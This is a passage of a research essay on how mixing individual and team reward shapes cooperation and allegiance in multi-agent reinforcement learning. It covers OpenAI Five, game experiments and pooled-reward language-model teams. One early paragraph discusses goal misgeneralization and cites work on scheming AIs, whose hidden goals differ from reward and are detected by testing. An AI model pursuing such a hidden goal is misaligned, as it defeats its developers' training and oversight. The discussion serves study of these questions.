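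A policy has an allegiance to the team, as defined at the start, if its choices favour the team across many unfamiliar conflicts. This definition applies whatever is going on inside the network, so it does not depend on how this debate ends. If the choices favour the team only in situations close to training, they are better described as habits.

Even if a policy has a goal, it may be the wrong one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the reward doesn't match what the designers want, from goal misgeneralization, where the policy learns a different goal from the one intended. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct, if the true goal is correlated with other events. In OpenAI Five's training the correlation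 was perfect, because every teammate was a copy and every copy on the same side shared the reward. More games of the same kind could not have separated loyalty to teammates from loyalty to the copies on one's own side.

One reply is that training can remove some of the alternatives. *Scheming AIs* points out that if a goal is easy to separate from reward, developers can detect it by putting the model where pursuing that goal earns little reward, and can then penalise it. OpenAI Five's self-play did this for loyalty to all copies, including those on the enemy team, because a policy that spared enemy copies would have lost reward.

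The inputs also make loyalty to the team easier to learn than loyalty to agents with the same weights. Berner and colleagues list an input for every unit on the map that indicates whether the unit is on the hero's own team, but no input indicates which network controls it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) offers another reply, which it labels as speculation. It suggests that different settings of a reward function would train different internal goals into an agent. If so, networks trained at τ = 0.3 and τ = 1 would probably differ in their goals as well as their behaviour. We would still need to find out what each network's goal was, because a network could become more helpful as τ rose whether it favoured its team or its copies.

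### Measuring the switching ratio

The simplest test offers a policy many chances to help at a cost to itself, with different ratios of gain to cost, and finds the ratio at which it begins to accept. If a network has learned to maximise its blended reward, this is the switching ratio from the mixing formula. Writing k for the ratio, k = 1 + n(1 − τ)/τ. Solving for τ gives

τ = n/(n + k − 1)

An experimenter who observes k can therefore work out which team spirit would produce it:

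| Observed switching ratio (k) | Implied τ, team of two | Implied τ, team of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 21 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Here n is the size of the team in training, even if the test involves only two heroes. A policy that never helps at any ratio behaves as if τ were zero. A ratio below 1 means the policy gives up more than its teammate gains, which no τ from 0 to 1 can explain. In that case, either the experimenter has missed some benefit of helping or the policy is following a habit such as healing whenever it can.

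OpenAI Five's published rewards are enough to design such offers. By our calculation, restoring half of a teammate's health is worth 0.56 to a teammate at half health and 1.27 to one at 5%. If the spell uses a tenth of the support's mana, the support loses 0.075, so the teammate gains 7.5 or 17 times what the support loses. If it uses three tenths, the ratios are 2.5 and 5.7. An experimenter could vary the ratio by changing either the teammate's health or the amount of mana the spell uses.

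Because the policy samples its actions, its rate of helping will probably rise gradually with the ratio, and we can take k to be the ratio at which it helps half the time. With a hundred trials at one ratio, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the policy helped in 10% of trials at a ratio of 2, 50% at 4 and 90% at 8, k would be 4 and the implied τ for a team of five would be 0.63.

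The formula also predicts different switching ratios for OpenAI's two final networks, 1 for OpenAI Five and 2.25 for Rerun. If a hero could give up 1 point to gain a teammate 1.5 points, OpenAI Five should make the trade and Rerun should not.

A single ratio can't rule out a habit, because a policy that has only learned to heal badly hurt teammates also has a threshold. Repeating the measurement with other kinds of help, such as leaving gold for a teammate or drawing an enemy away, helps. A policy that weighs its teammates' rewards in general should switch at about the same ratio each time. If the ratio k is 2 for healing and 15 for gold, the policy has probably learned two separate habits, or has learned one kind of help much better than the other.

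### Changing the teammate, the opponent and the reward

The switching ratio measures how much weight a teammate receives but not why. A policy that favours its own stream at τ = 1, one that favours its team and one that favours its copies may all switch at 1 when every teammate is a copy. Three further changes can separate them:

| What the policy favours | Costly help to a copy on its team | A human or another network replaces that teammate | A copy joins the opposing side | The agent sees a lower team spirit |
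|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward stream | Helps above the ratio set by τ | Same ratio | Fights it like any enemy | Helps less |
| Its team | Helps above a steady ratio | Same ratio | Fights it like any enemy | No change |
| Heroes with the same weights | Helps above a steady ratio | Helps less | Spares it, even at a cost | No change |
| Nobody in general (habits) | Helps in familiar situations, with no steady ratio | Helps less if the newcomer plays unfamiliarly | Fights it, as in self-play | Changes only where training linked the input to the habit |

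Replacing a teammate tests for loyalty to copies only if the swap changes what the policy observes. If an experimenter secretly swaps the controller of a teammate's hero and the policy's observations stay the same, its action probabilities cannot change, so equal treatment would not be evidence for or against allegiance.

The experimenter therefore has to give the policy some sign of who controls each agent, such as a label, and the network has to learn what the label means. It could learn this by training on teams that mix copies and strangers. But if training pools reward across the whole team, it also rewards the policy for helping agents labelled as strangers. The test then measures whether a preference for copies survives training that works against it.

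Testing a policy against an opposing copy requires similar care, because OpenAI Five's copies already fought one another in self-play. A more informative test would offer the policy two enemy heroes to attack, one controlled by a copy and the other by a different network of equal skill. If the policy attacks the other network's hero even when killing the copy's hero would earn more, the reward it gives up measures how much weight it places on the copy.

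The last change distinguishes a policy that favours its own stream from one that favours its team, which training at τ = 1 cannot do. Suppose a network trains with several values of team spirit and receives the current value as an input, as in OpenAI's abandoned trial. The experimenter then sets that input to a value not used in training. If the network trained at τ = 0.5 and τ = 1, an input of 0.75 should give a team of five a switching ratio of 2.7, between the trained ratios of 6 and 1.

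A network could reach 2.7 by blending two habits, but this would be harder for a kind of help it had encountered in training at only one displayed value. If healing spells appeared only in training games at τ = 1, and the network healed less when the displayed value fell to 0.5, it would be applying the displayed weight to a new case. If it healed just as often, it might favour its team or simply have a habit of healing. Measuring its switching ratio in unfamiliar situations would help to distinguish these two explanations.

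### Other reasons to help or refuse

Helping a teammate often benefits the helper later. Suppose a hero gives up 1 point to help a teammate, who later helps win half a point of team reward for every hero. At τ = 0.3, the sacrifice lowers the helper's blended reward by 0.76, but the later team reward restores 0.5. Each point the teammate gains from the help adds 0.06 to the helper's blended reward, so a gain of about 4.3 makes up the remaining 0.26. An observer who counted only the immediate effects would record a switching ratio of 4.3 and infer a team spirit of 0.6, twice the true value.

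A tester can save the game at the moment of choice and play it out many times, forcing the hero to help in half of the continuations and to refuse in the other half. The difference in each hero's average raw reward between the two halves gives the full loss to the helper and the full gain to the teammate. If the helper earns more raw reward itself by helping, the case can't test for sacrifice. Ending the game right after the choice would not solve this problem, because the policy learned in games that continued and would still act as if the rescued teammate were about to be useful.

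Differences in skill can look like favouritism. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by healing a teammate, a rescued copy goes on to earn 3 and a rescued human goes on to earn 2. A policy with a switching ratio of 2.25 will heal the copy and let the human die, although it gives both the same weight. Experimenters can avoid mistaking one for the other by comparing teammates at the same ratio of gain to loss, rather than at the same level of health. They can estimate that ratio for another network by replaying a saved game hundreds of times, but getting people to replay one moment that often would be much harder.

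Pooled reward can also make a policy look less helpful than it is. Suppose four copies can each heal the same teammate by giving up 1 point of reward, the first heal is worth 3 points, and a second adds nothing. At τ = 1, the best outcome is for exactly one copy to heal. If the copies cannot tell themselves apart or see what the others are about to do, their best shared policy is for each to heal with a probability of about 31%. The teammate is then healed 77% of the time, but each copy does not heal 69% of the time, even though a heal is worth three times the reward given up. Testing one possible helper at a time removes this reason not to heal.

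A copy may also do little because pooled reward reinforced its idleness when its teammates succeeded. Until further games correct this, the copy is free-riding, and its failure to help could reflect unfinished training rather than selfishness. Checking whether it takes easy opportunities to benefit itself would show whether it has learned to act at all.

Copies that train only with one another can develop conventions. A hurt carry might always step back towards the support just before a heal, and the support might learn to wait for that step. The support would then fail to heal a human who stood still, or a strong network from another training run that didn't make that step. It would seem to prefer copies when it was only responding to a familiar movement.

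An experimenter could separate the two by letting a copy control the carry until just before the choice, then handing control to another player, with a label to mark the change. The support would have seen the usual movement in every trial, so any difference in its behaviour would have to come from the label. Training each network with many different partners would also make private conventions less useful.

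### OpenAI Five's games with human teammates

In OpenAI's April 2019 exhibition match, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played against two others, Capitalist and ODPixel. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the human players at the event teamed up with three bots. If so, each side had two humans and three copies, and every copy had human teammates to help and other copies to fight.

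This comes close to setting an agent's loyalty to its team against its loyalty to copies with the same weights. The arrangement continued in the public games that followed, where 18,689 players took part in the cooperative mode and 15,019 in the competitive one, according to WIN.gg. Learning was switched off, so every game used the same version of the network, and an analyst could have combined the games to measure a single policy.

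OpenAI described the result as "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". It had considered a cooperative match at The International the year before, but had assumed this would need dedicated training. Testers said they felt supported by the copies, learned from them and generally had fun. OpenAI wrote that it had easily "turned a competitive AI into a cooperative one". However, the copies had already learned to cooperate with the other heroes on their side, and people were now playing some of those heroes.

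The games do count against the extreme possibility that the copies' teamwork depended entirely on having a copy in every position. Whatever conventions and information the copies shared, play did not collapse without a full set of them. This is a finding about ability, and the testers' reports are reasonable evidence for it.

They are much weaker evidence about allegiance. Sheever said that her Viper, in dying for her, had "believed in me", and that she didn't get that a lot from human teammates. She was comparing a copy with the people she usually plays with. To detect loyalty among copies, we would need to know whether the same Viper would have taken a greater risk for another copy. A risky death was also not unusual for the system. Berner and colleagues say that human players are often cautious when their hero has low health, while OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack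 with a weakened hero was worth the risk. A copy that died making such an attack beside Sheever could have done the same beside any teammate.

Even a careful count of how often the copies helped humans and other copies might not have separated the possibilities. Equal help would fit a policy that favours its team, a policy that favours its own reward stream (because the training reward averaged over every hero on the side), or a habit of helping allied heroes. It would count against loyalty to the same weights only if the copies could tell which heroes were human. They had no label for this. Each copy had a memory, so it might have worked this out from how a hero moved, but the copies trained only with other copies as teammates and so had no reason to learn to do so.

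Unequal help would be just as hard to interpret. The copies might heal humans less often because the humans made poorer use of their health, or more often because the humans got hurt more. Kill records would be hard to interpret too, since the copies might kill more human opponents than opposing copies simply because the humans were easier to kill.

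## Game experiments that varied the mix and measured conduct

Every copy in OpenAI Five's public games came from the same training run, so those games cannot show how the copies would have behaved under a different reward mix. Researchers working with smaller games have trained agents at several mixes and recorded their conduct and scores. Most gave each agent its own network, so their results show how sharing reward changes conduct in general. Only a traffic simulation from 2021 clearly ran every agent on the same weights.

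### Pong players that lose by scoring

In the video game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and one scores when the other misses. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) trained a separate network for each player. A player that missed the ball always lost 1. The researchers varied the reward for scoring in nine steps, from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, where both players lost equally whenever the ball went out.

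The non-positive half of this range is equivalent to mixing rewards with team spirit τ. If the raw rewards are −1 for missing and 0 for scoring, mixing gives −(1 − τ/2) to the player that misses and −τ/2 to the other. Apart from the overall scale, a scoring reward of −0.5 is therefore equivalent to τ = 0.67, and a scoring reward of −1 is equivalent to full pooling (τ = 1). When the scoring reward is positive, each player gains from the other's loss, which no τ from 0 to 1 can produce.

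| Reward for scoring | Equivalent τ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | none | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | none | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | none | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.86 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

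Rallies became shorter as the scoring reward fell to zero. They then lengthened slightly before jumping from 6 hits to several hundred. The players had found a pattern in which both stay at the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally. A random move can shift a paddle in only one direction there, so mistakes are easier to correct. They reached this pattern in only some rallies, and the standard deviations at the last two settings are about as large as the averages.

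The reward had favoured endless rallies well before the jump. At −0.25, both players were already penalised whenever the ball went out, yet a point lasted only about five hits. The jump probably came from the players discovering a technique, which a stronger shared penalty made more likely, rather than from a sudden change in their objective.

Serving changed more gradually. The player that has just scored must press a button to restart the game, and players took longer to do so as the reward for scoring fell. When that reward was zero or negative, they waited about as long as if they served only by accident. Once a new point can only reduce their reward, they do best by not playing. The same reward produced the longest rallies, even though an observer might see the slow serving as laziness.

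It would also be hard to infer the reward from rally length alone. Rivals with a scoring reward of 0.5 averaged 6.9 hits, and partners at −0.5 averaged 6.2. These figures come from ten games at each setting, so they don't show how much the results would differ for a second pair of networks trained on the same rewards.

### How much sharing ends defection

Later work moved to social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) used game theory to calculate how much reward players must exchange to make cooperating each player's best choice whatever the others do. This condition is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which only requires that no player gain by being the only one to depart from the best outcome.

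Games that look alike can need very different amounts of reward sharing. In some games, adding players doesn't have to make cooperation harder, provided each player shares with the right players. In other games, players in a large group may have to give away almost all of their reward.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which more sharing changes a rational player's conduct only at certain thresholds. Each player has $1 and can pay any part of it into a fund, which multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest and divides the total equally. Suppose there are five players, and the fund triples the first 50 cents from each and multiplies anything further by 1.5. Under the formula, a player should contribute nothing when τ is below 0.5, 50 cents when τ is between 0.5 and 0.875, and the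 whole dollar when τ is higher.

The 2025 experiments measured the threshold with learning agents in two games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the patch, and not at all once the patch is empty. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it.

Willis and colleagues trained a separate PPO network for each agent, without parameter sharing, so that different agents could learn different policies. The agents first learned from individual reward, then continued training as the researchers made them share more and more of it. This was a hard test of reward sharing because the agents had already learned selfish policies.

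The researchers set the amount of sharing by its switching ratio. Converting the ratio to τ for seven agents gives:

| Switching ratio | τ | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 1.67 | 0.91 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubled between the first two rows and then levelled off. Agents trained without sharing typically took the last apple in a patch, while those trained at the threshold held back more. In Cleanup, the total rose over a wider range. Even selfish agents tended to clean the river, but cooperative ones typically started when it was less polluted.

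Willis and colleagues place the Cleanup threshold between ratios of 2 and 2.5. The total was lower at 2.5 than at 2, with a P value of 0.06, and they treated anything below 0.1 as a real difference. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the threshold would be one step higher. Each average comes from only five training runs.

The threshold also depends on the policies agents start with. Agents whose starting policies had only played alone learned to cooperate even when sharing was slightly below the threshold, although more slowly. It seems to take more sharing to undo selfish behavior than to prevent it. If this holds in other games, a schedule like OpenAI's, which starts with mostly individual reward, may need a higher final τ than training without a selfish stage.

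McKee and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in their versions of the two games. They trained populations of 30 agents, each with its own policy and a target angle for dividing reward, and drew five at a time to play. In populations with varied angles, the total reward from harvesting rose steadily from 553 at an average angle of 15° to 1,168 at 75°. In Cleanup, total reward stayed near zero up to 45°, then reached 319 at 60° and 1,939 at 75°.

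One likely reason for the difference is the agents' starting skill. Willis and colleagues started the Cleanup agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest, so more sharing only had to make cleaning more worthwhile. McKee and colleagues don't describe a similar head start. An agent that has never seen a clean river lead to apples can't learn to clean for others' benefit, however much of their reward it shares. The sharp rise may therefore mark the point where some populations discovered cleaning. At 60°, the standard deviation was larger than the average, as one would expect if only some populations had discovered it.

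Conduct changed more smoothly among agents that had already learned the game. McKee and colleagues took one successful population for each game, with angles averaging 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. Agents with higher angles removed more pollution, with a slope of 1.68, presumably in units per degree. They were also more likely to start cleaning while they could still see unharvested apples. In the harvesting game, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which made it easier to avoid stripping a patch bare.

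### Cooperation beyond the team

These experiments treated all the agents as one group, but Radke and colleagues divided 25 agents, each with its own network, into five teams. They repeatedly paired the agents to play a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperated lost between 1 and 3 points, and its partner gained 5. Each agent could see which team its partner belonged to, so it could learn to help teammates and exploit everyone else.

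Agents with purely individual reward quickly learned to defect against everyone, and agents that pooled reward across all 25 learned to cooperate with everyone. A third group pooled reward only within their team. When agents gave up 1 point to cooperate and partners were equally likely to come from any team, this group cooperated with their teammates. Almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, even though this lost their team a point and gained it nothing in that round.

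Radke and colleagues suggest that pooling made the reward for each choice less variable, and that rounds with teammates strongly reinforced cooperation. If so, agents may have applied what they learned about teammates to outsiders because one network handled both. An observer who saw only their conduct would have concluded that they shared reward with the whole population. A test of allegiance has to rule out habits like this one, in which agents help others whose gains are not part of their own reward.

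Agents with full team reward learned to cooperate in only five of the nine combinations of cost and pairing that the researchers tried. Cooperation generally fell as the cost rose or as agents kept more of their own reward. At a cost of 1, agents still cooperated when the weight on their own reward was 0.2, especially if most of the remaining weight was on their team.

### Who does the work when reward is shared

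In the game Cleanup, one job earns no direct reward, so the game can show how agents divide unrewarded work. Radke and colleagues trained six PPO agents in three teams of two under 21 credos, which set how much weight an agent gives to its own reward, its team's reward and the reward of all agents. They don't state whether these agents shared a network. The table shows the roles in a typical run and the average reward per agent for four of the credos.

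| Weights (self, team, all) | Division of labour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Four cleaners, two pickers | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | Two cleaners, four pickers | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners, four main pickers | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | Two cleaners, four pickers | 299.4 |

The roles come from single runs that the researchers chose as representative, and they match the averages only loosely. In the second row, for example, four pickers with about 600 apples each would give an average of 400.

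When all reward was pooled, too many agents cleaned, a job that earns no reward of its own. Each cleaner received a share of the apples that the two pickers collected, so it had little reason to learn to pick apples itself. Cleaning is useful work, so these agents were not free-riding in the usual sense.

Free-riding appeared when agents kept more of their own reward. In the third row, one team divided into a cleaner and a picker. On a second team, the agent that might have cleaned spent part of its time picking apples that grew because of the first team's cleaner. The remaining team had no full-time cleaner. When the weight on team reward rose from 0.6 to 0.8, two teams each had a cleaner, and the river stayed clean enough for four pickers.

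McKee and colleagues found a more extreme division of labour when all agents had a target angle of 90°, at which all the reward should go to others. Most of these agents gave up earning and supported the group, while a few collected the apples. Equality in the harvesting game (from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same) fell from 0.97 at 45° to 0.29 at 90°, while total reward more than doubled. The few agents that collected apples acted against their own target, since some agent had to receive what the others gave up.

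Such agents have dropped their own task, which McKee and colleagues regard as a failure to learn a general policy. An agent that only cleans is useful among pickers but much less useful among other cleaners. Populations with varied angles had higher median reward, averaging 14.4 in Cleanup compared with 4.2 for populations where every agent had the same angle.

The choice of measure can hide this division of labor. Radke and colleagues calculated equality from the reward after sharing, so a fully pooled population counts as perfectly equal even if two agents pick all the apples. Willis and colleagues looked at recordings as well as totals. In one Cleanup run without sharing, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with shared reward, one of the three cleaned full-time, harvested nothing, and received reward only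 from the apples the others picked.

*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure each agent's contribution when the whole team receives one reward. At every step, the software copies the game, makes one agent do nothing in the copy, and records how much less reward the team receives. The average difference is the agent's importance. In tests on level-based foraging and the robot warehouse, this measure closely tracked the agents' individual rewards.

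They used the measure to investigate why teams with one shared network had done better in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. Without parameter sharing, the agents' contributions varied more, with some doing much more of the work than others. This suggests that agents sharing a network may be less prone to free-riding than agents with separate networks, since the shared network learns from the agents that do the work and the idle ones use the same weights.

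However, the measure counts only the reward in the same step. A cleaner in Cleanup would score zero, because the apples grow later and somebody else picks them. A support that left gold for the carry in Dota 2 would also score zero. To detect free-riding in such games, an experimenter would have to run each copy of the game long enough to include the delayed benefit.

Agents that share a network can still specialise if its inputs distinguish them. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, cites a 2019 hide-and-seek game in which agents with shared weights and a team reward developed a division of labour.

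### One driving policy with a variable weight

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) varied the mix in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, where one network drove every car. Their simulated roads started with 10 to 40 cars, each trying to reach its own destination. An angle called social value orientation set the mix. At 0° each car's reward depended only on its own result, and at 90° it was the average reward of nearby cars.

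In a preliminary experiment on a simplified roundabout, the researchers gave each car a random angle from 0° to 90° in every episode and included the angle in the network's input. After training, they set all the cars to the same angle and repeated the test at different angles. The share of cars that reached their destinations was highest at an intermediate angle.

This resembles the trial that OpenAI abandoned, in which the network could observe its own team spirit. The weights stayed the same during the test, so the results differed because the network responded to the angle. A policy that only favoured other copies of itself should not have driven differently when the angle changed. But the network had trained on the whole range of angles, so it might have learned a separate driving habit for each part of the range. Peng and colleagues plotted the cars' success but not their conduct. Counting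 how often cars gave way at each angle would have shown whether they traded their own delay against others' at a consistent rate.

In the main experiments, the software adjusted the average angle and its spread during training to raise the reward of all the cars together. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations over eight training runs, for this method and for three fixed rewards.

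| Reward for each car | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Average of nearby cars | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Average of all cars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adjusted mix | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

The mix helped most at the intersection, where cars had to work out which should go first. Cars trained by the other methods tended to rush into the middle and block one another. With the adjusted mix, cars gave way, queued and sometimes reversed to make room, but they also cut in and rushed at times. The researchers show these behaviours in plots of the cars' paths but do not count how often they occurred.

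Full pooling failed completely. Peng and colleagues say this is because it is hard to connect one car's actions with the average reward of all the cars. The way they calculated the pooled reward may also have contributed. A car received the average only while it was on the road, so it had a reason not to arrive if the other cars' rewards were positive. Dota 2 doesn't have this problem, because all five heroes stay in the game until it ends. This failure is therefore weak evidence about full pooling in general.

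Another test used a simple set of rules to drive some of the cars. The cars trained on the adjusted mix coped better with these unfamiliar drivers than cars trained on individual reward did. The test resembles replacing a teammate to test allegiance, but it measured how well the cars drove, not whether they gave way less often to strangers.

Recent work on shared networks has mostly studied topics other than the mix of individual and team reward. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all agents in a population use a single network to choose between cooperating and defecting. The paper also tests giving each group its own network, to check whether sharing across the population causes the failures of cooperation.

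*COSAC* (2026) varies a reward mix for a team of agents answering multiple-choice questions. One part of the reward is the fraction of agents that answer correctly. The other is the fraction that agree with the most common answer, or zero if that answer is wrong. The two parts are equal whenever the most common answer is right, so the mix matters only when that answer is wrong. Every agent receives the same reward at every setting, so the experiment changes the team's goal but not how reward is divided among the agents. *COSAC* reports how fast the teams learned.

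### Why partial mixing can beat full pooling

Radke and colleagues judged each Cleanup population by its average reward. With full pooling, every agent receives that average, so a better division of labour would have earned every agent more. The fully pooled agents were therefore trained to maximise the same quantity they were judged on, so their lower score must come from how they learned.

Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment explains their result, since it becomes harder as more agents share a reward. With full pooling among six agents, an apple adds 0.17 to each agent's reward, whoever picks it. When agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the average, an agent gets 0.33 for an apple it picks and 0.13 for one picked by another agent. This difference makes it easier for an agent that tries picking apples to learn that doing so is useful.

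The agents may also have been stuck with four cleaners and two pickers because no agent could improve the result by changing jobs alone, even if two could improve it by changing together. A little self-interest can break this arrangement, because an agent may then gain by switching even when the group loses. With the same weights, a cleaner that would pick 500 apples for itself gains by switching as long as the group's total falls by less than 750.

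In that case, partial mixing helps because it gives the agents a different aim, which could just as easily make their results worse. An experimenter could test whether the agents were stuck by making one of the four cleaners pick apples for many episodes. If the group's total rose, the agents had missed an improvement that was available to each of them. A fall would mean they were stuck, because one cleaner could not raise the total by switching to apples alone.

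Other results also support the learning explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent chooses between only two actions, full pooling reached the best possible outcome, so partial mixing could not do better. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with fully pooled reward together collected less than one agent alone. They would all have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner, so they failed to learn behaviour that would have earned a much higher pooled reward.

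Willis and colleagues also compared reward mixes using agents that had previously played only alone. Full pooling and the threshold mix both led to cooperation, and the threshold mix gave the best performance in both games. They suggest that keeping more individual reward makes credit assignment easier and discourages lazy agents, but they did not test these causes separately.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) argue that adding the two rewards together makes learning swing between them. They trained four simulated bodyguards, each with its own policy, to protect someone moving through a crowd. The team reward depended on the threat to that person, and each guard's individual reward depended on keeping a suitable distance. Estimating the two returns separately gave better and more stable results. The guards'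 individual reward concerned manners more than protection. In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent's own apples are part of the team's total, so rewarding them separately still encourages something the team needs.

Sharing reward can also be unnecessary. In a third game by Willis and colleagues, five agents ate mushrooms that rewarded either the eater or the group, and more sharing slightly lowered the total reward. Eating the kind that rewarded everyone was in each agent's own interest, because more of that kind then grew for others to eat. This benefit came so much later that agents learned of it only when the researchers added players one at a time.

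If partial mixing does better mainly because it makes good conduct easier to find, agents that have found it should keep it when pooling increases. The staged training in Commons Harvest somewhat supports this. The agents learned restraint at a switching ratio of 2.5, and their total reward stayed about the same as the ratio fell to 1.67. But in Cleanup, one of the five runs became unstable once the agents kept very little of their own reward, so heavy pooling may sometimes disrupt conduct agents have already learned.

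## Language-model teams trained on one pooled reward

Several copies of one language model can work on a task together by sending messages and using software tools. *Avalon-M1*, from the company General Reasoning, describes such a team, trained on fully pooled reward throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers also took copies from different stages of training and had them play games in which individual and group interests conflict. OpenAI did not report a test of this kind for its Dota heroes.

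### One advantage for every token

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them per token. One copy acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, which are more copies of the model. It gives each specialist a role, such as "Data Engineer", and a written role description. The copies work at the same time, share files, post on a message board and can read everything a teammate has read or written, including its reasoning. Because the copies have identical weights, they can specialise only through the text they read, so the role description serves as agent indication.

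Rewards in these tasks are attached to tool calls, and the paper notes that different agents could therefore have different reward streams. With separate streams, a programmer whose call earned a reward would have kept it, and a tester who had found the crucial bug might have received nothing. The researchers chose to pool instead. They added up everything the copies earned:

organisation's reward = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

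where rₖ,ₜ is what copy k earned at token t.

Sixteen organisations attempt each task separately, and the training software compares their total rewards. If the totals average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an organisation that earns 0.7 has an advantage of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1. The update applies this advantage to every token its copies wrote, so a specialist's useless draft gets the same credit as the code that solved the task. Only comparison with many other attempts can show that the draft did not help.

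This is full pooling, with a switching ratio of 1. Using the sum instead of the average makes no difference when every organisation has the same number of copies. But here the chief executive decides how many copies to hire, and an average would have given a larger organisation a lower reward for earning the same total.

Credit spread this widely is very noisy because an attempt can last five hours and run to millions of tokens. The researchers relied on large batches, which grew from 200 groups of 16 attempts to 900 groups. OpenAI Five started with mostly individual reward to avoid such noise, but it also started with random weights. Avalon-M1-Mini could already write and reason, and had been trained on 38,374 examples produced by another model, GLM-5.2. It had fewer basic skills to learn from reward, which may be why it didn't need a stage of mostly individual reward.

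Two other rules affected how the copies worked together. The first penalised the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than the task allowed. The second was a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without it, an organisation that divided the work and finished early would have earned no more than a single copy that did everything slowly.

### What changed during training

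Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. With the final model, an organisation with eight specialists beat a single copy on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 percentage points on average across all 16. Most of this gain came from doing more work, since a single copy that had to write as many tokens as the whole organisation recovered about four-fifths of it. Eight copies that never communicated, with a ninth run of the model choosing among their answers, came within a point of the organisation on average. Cooperation mainly saved time, which the deadline rewarded. The organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single copy needed, and a little over half the time the eight independent copies needed.

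The copies also began to offer each other more help. Among organisations with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist's reasoning included plans or offers to help a teammate rose from 10% at the start of training towards 60% near the end. Later offers were often more specific. In a task about betting on American football, for example, a specialist looked in the shared files for a prediction model, found none, and messaged the teammate who was building it to ask about progress and offer help.

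Longer attempts explain part of this rise. Attempts lasted 1.3 hours on average early in training and 2.5 hours later, so specialists had more time to offer help at least once. At a constant hourly rate of offers, the extra time alone would have raised the share from 10% to about 18%. The mix of tasks also changed, because the software favoured tasks on which scores were moving. Neither factor seems likely to account for the whole increase.

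However, a copy gives up very little by offering help, and the count includes plans and offers whether or not the specialist followed through. The copies also don't have separate rewards, so we can't work out what the helper gave up. We therefore can't calculate a switching ratio from these figures.

Agents put more effort into peer review. The share of organisations in which one member checked another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% to 67%. Tokens spent writing and reading reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour, and because this is an hourly rate, longer attempts do not inflate it. A copy that only reviews is in the same position as a cleaner in the game Cleanup, and pooling rewards its work.

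The organisations also became more hierarchical. In software-building tasks, "lead" engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Leads usually wrote the core of the program themselves, and other specialists read a lead's work 15 times as often as they read one another's. The share of plans that divided a program into components, with a specialist for each, fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder plus testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

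The researchers recorded how output grew with the number of specialists, but did not measure free-riding directly. Their fitted curve implies that eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as many lines of code as one. They took about 5.3 times as many turns, so they were not simply idle. Output grew faster in open-ended tasks than in tasks with a fixed specification, where there may not have been enough work for every specialist.

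### Games between copies

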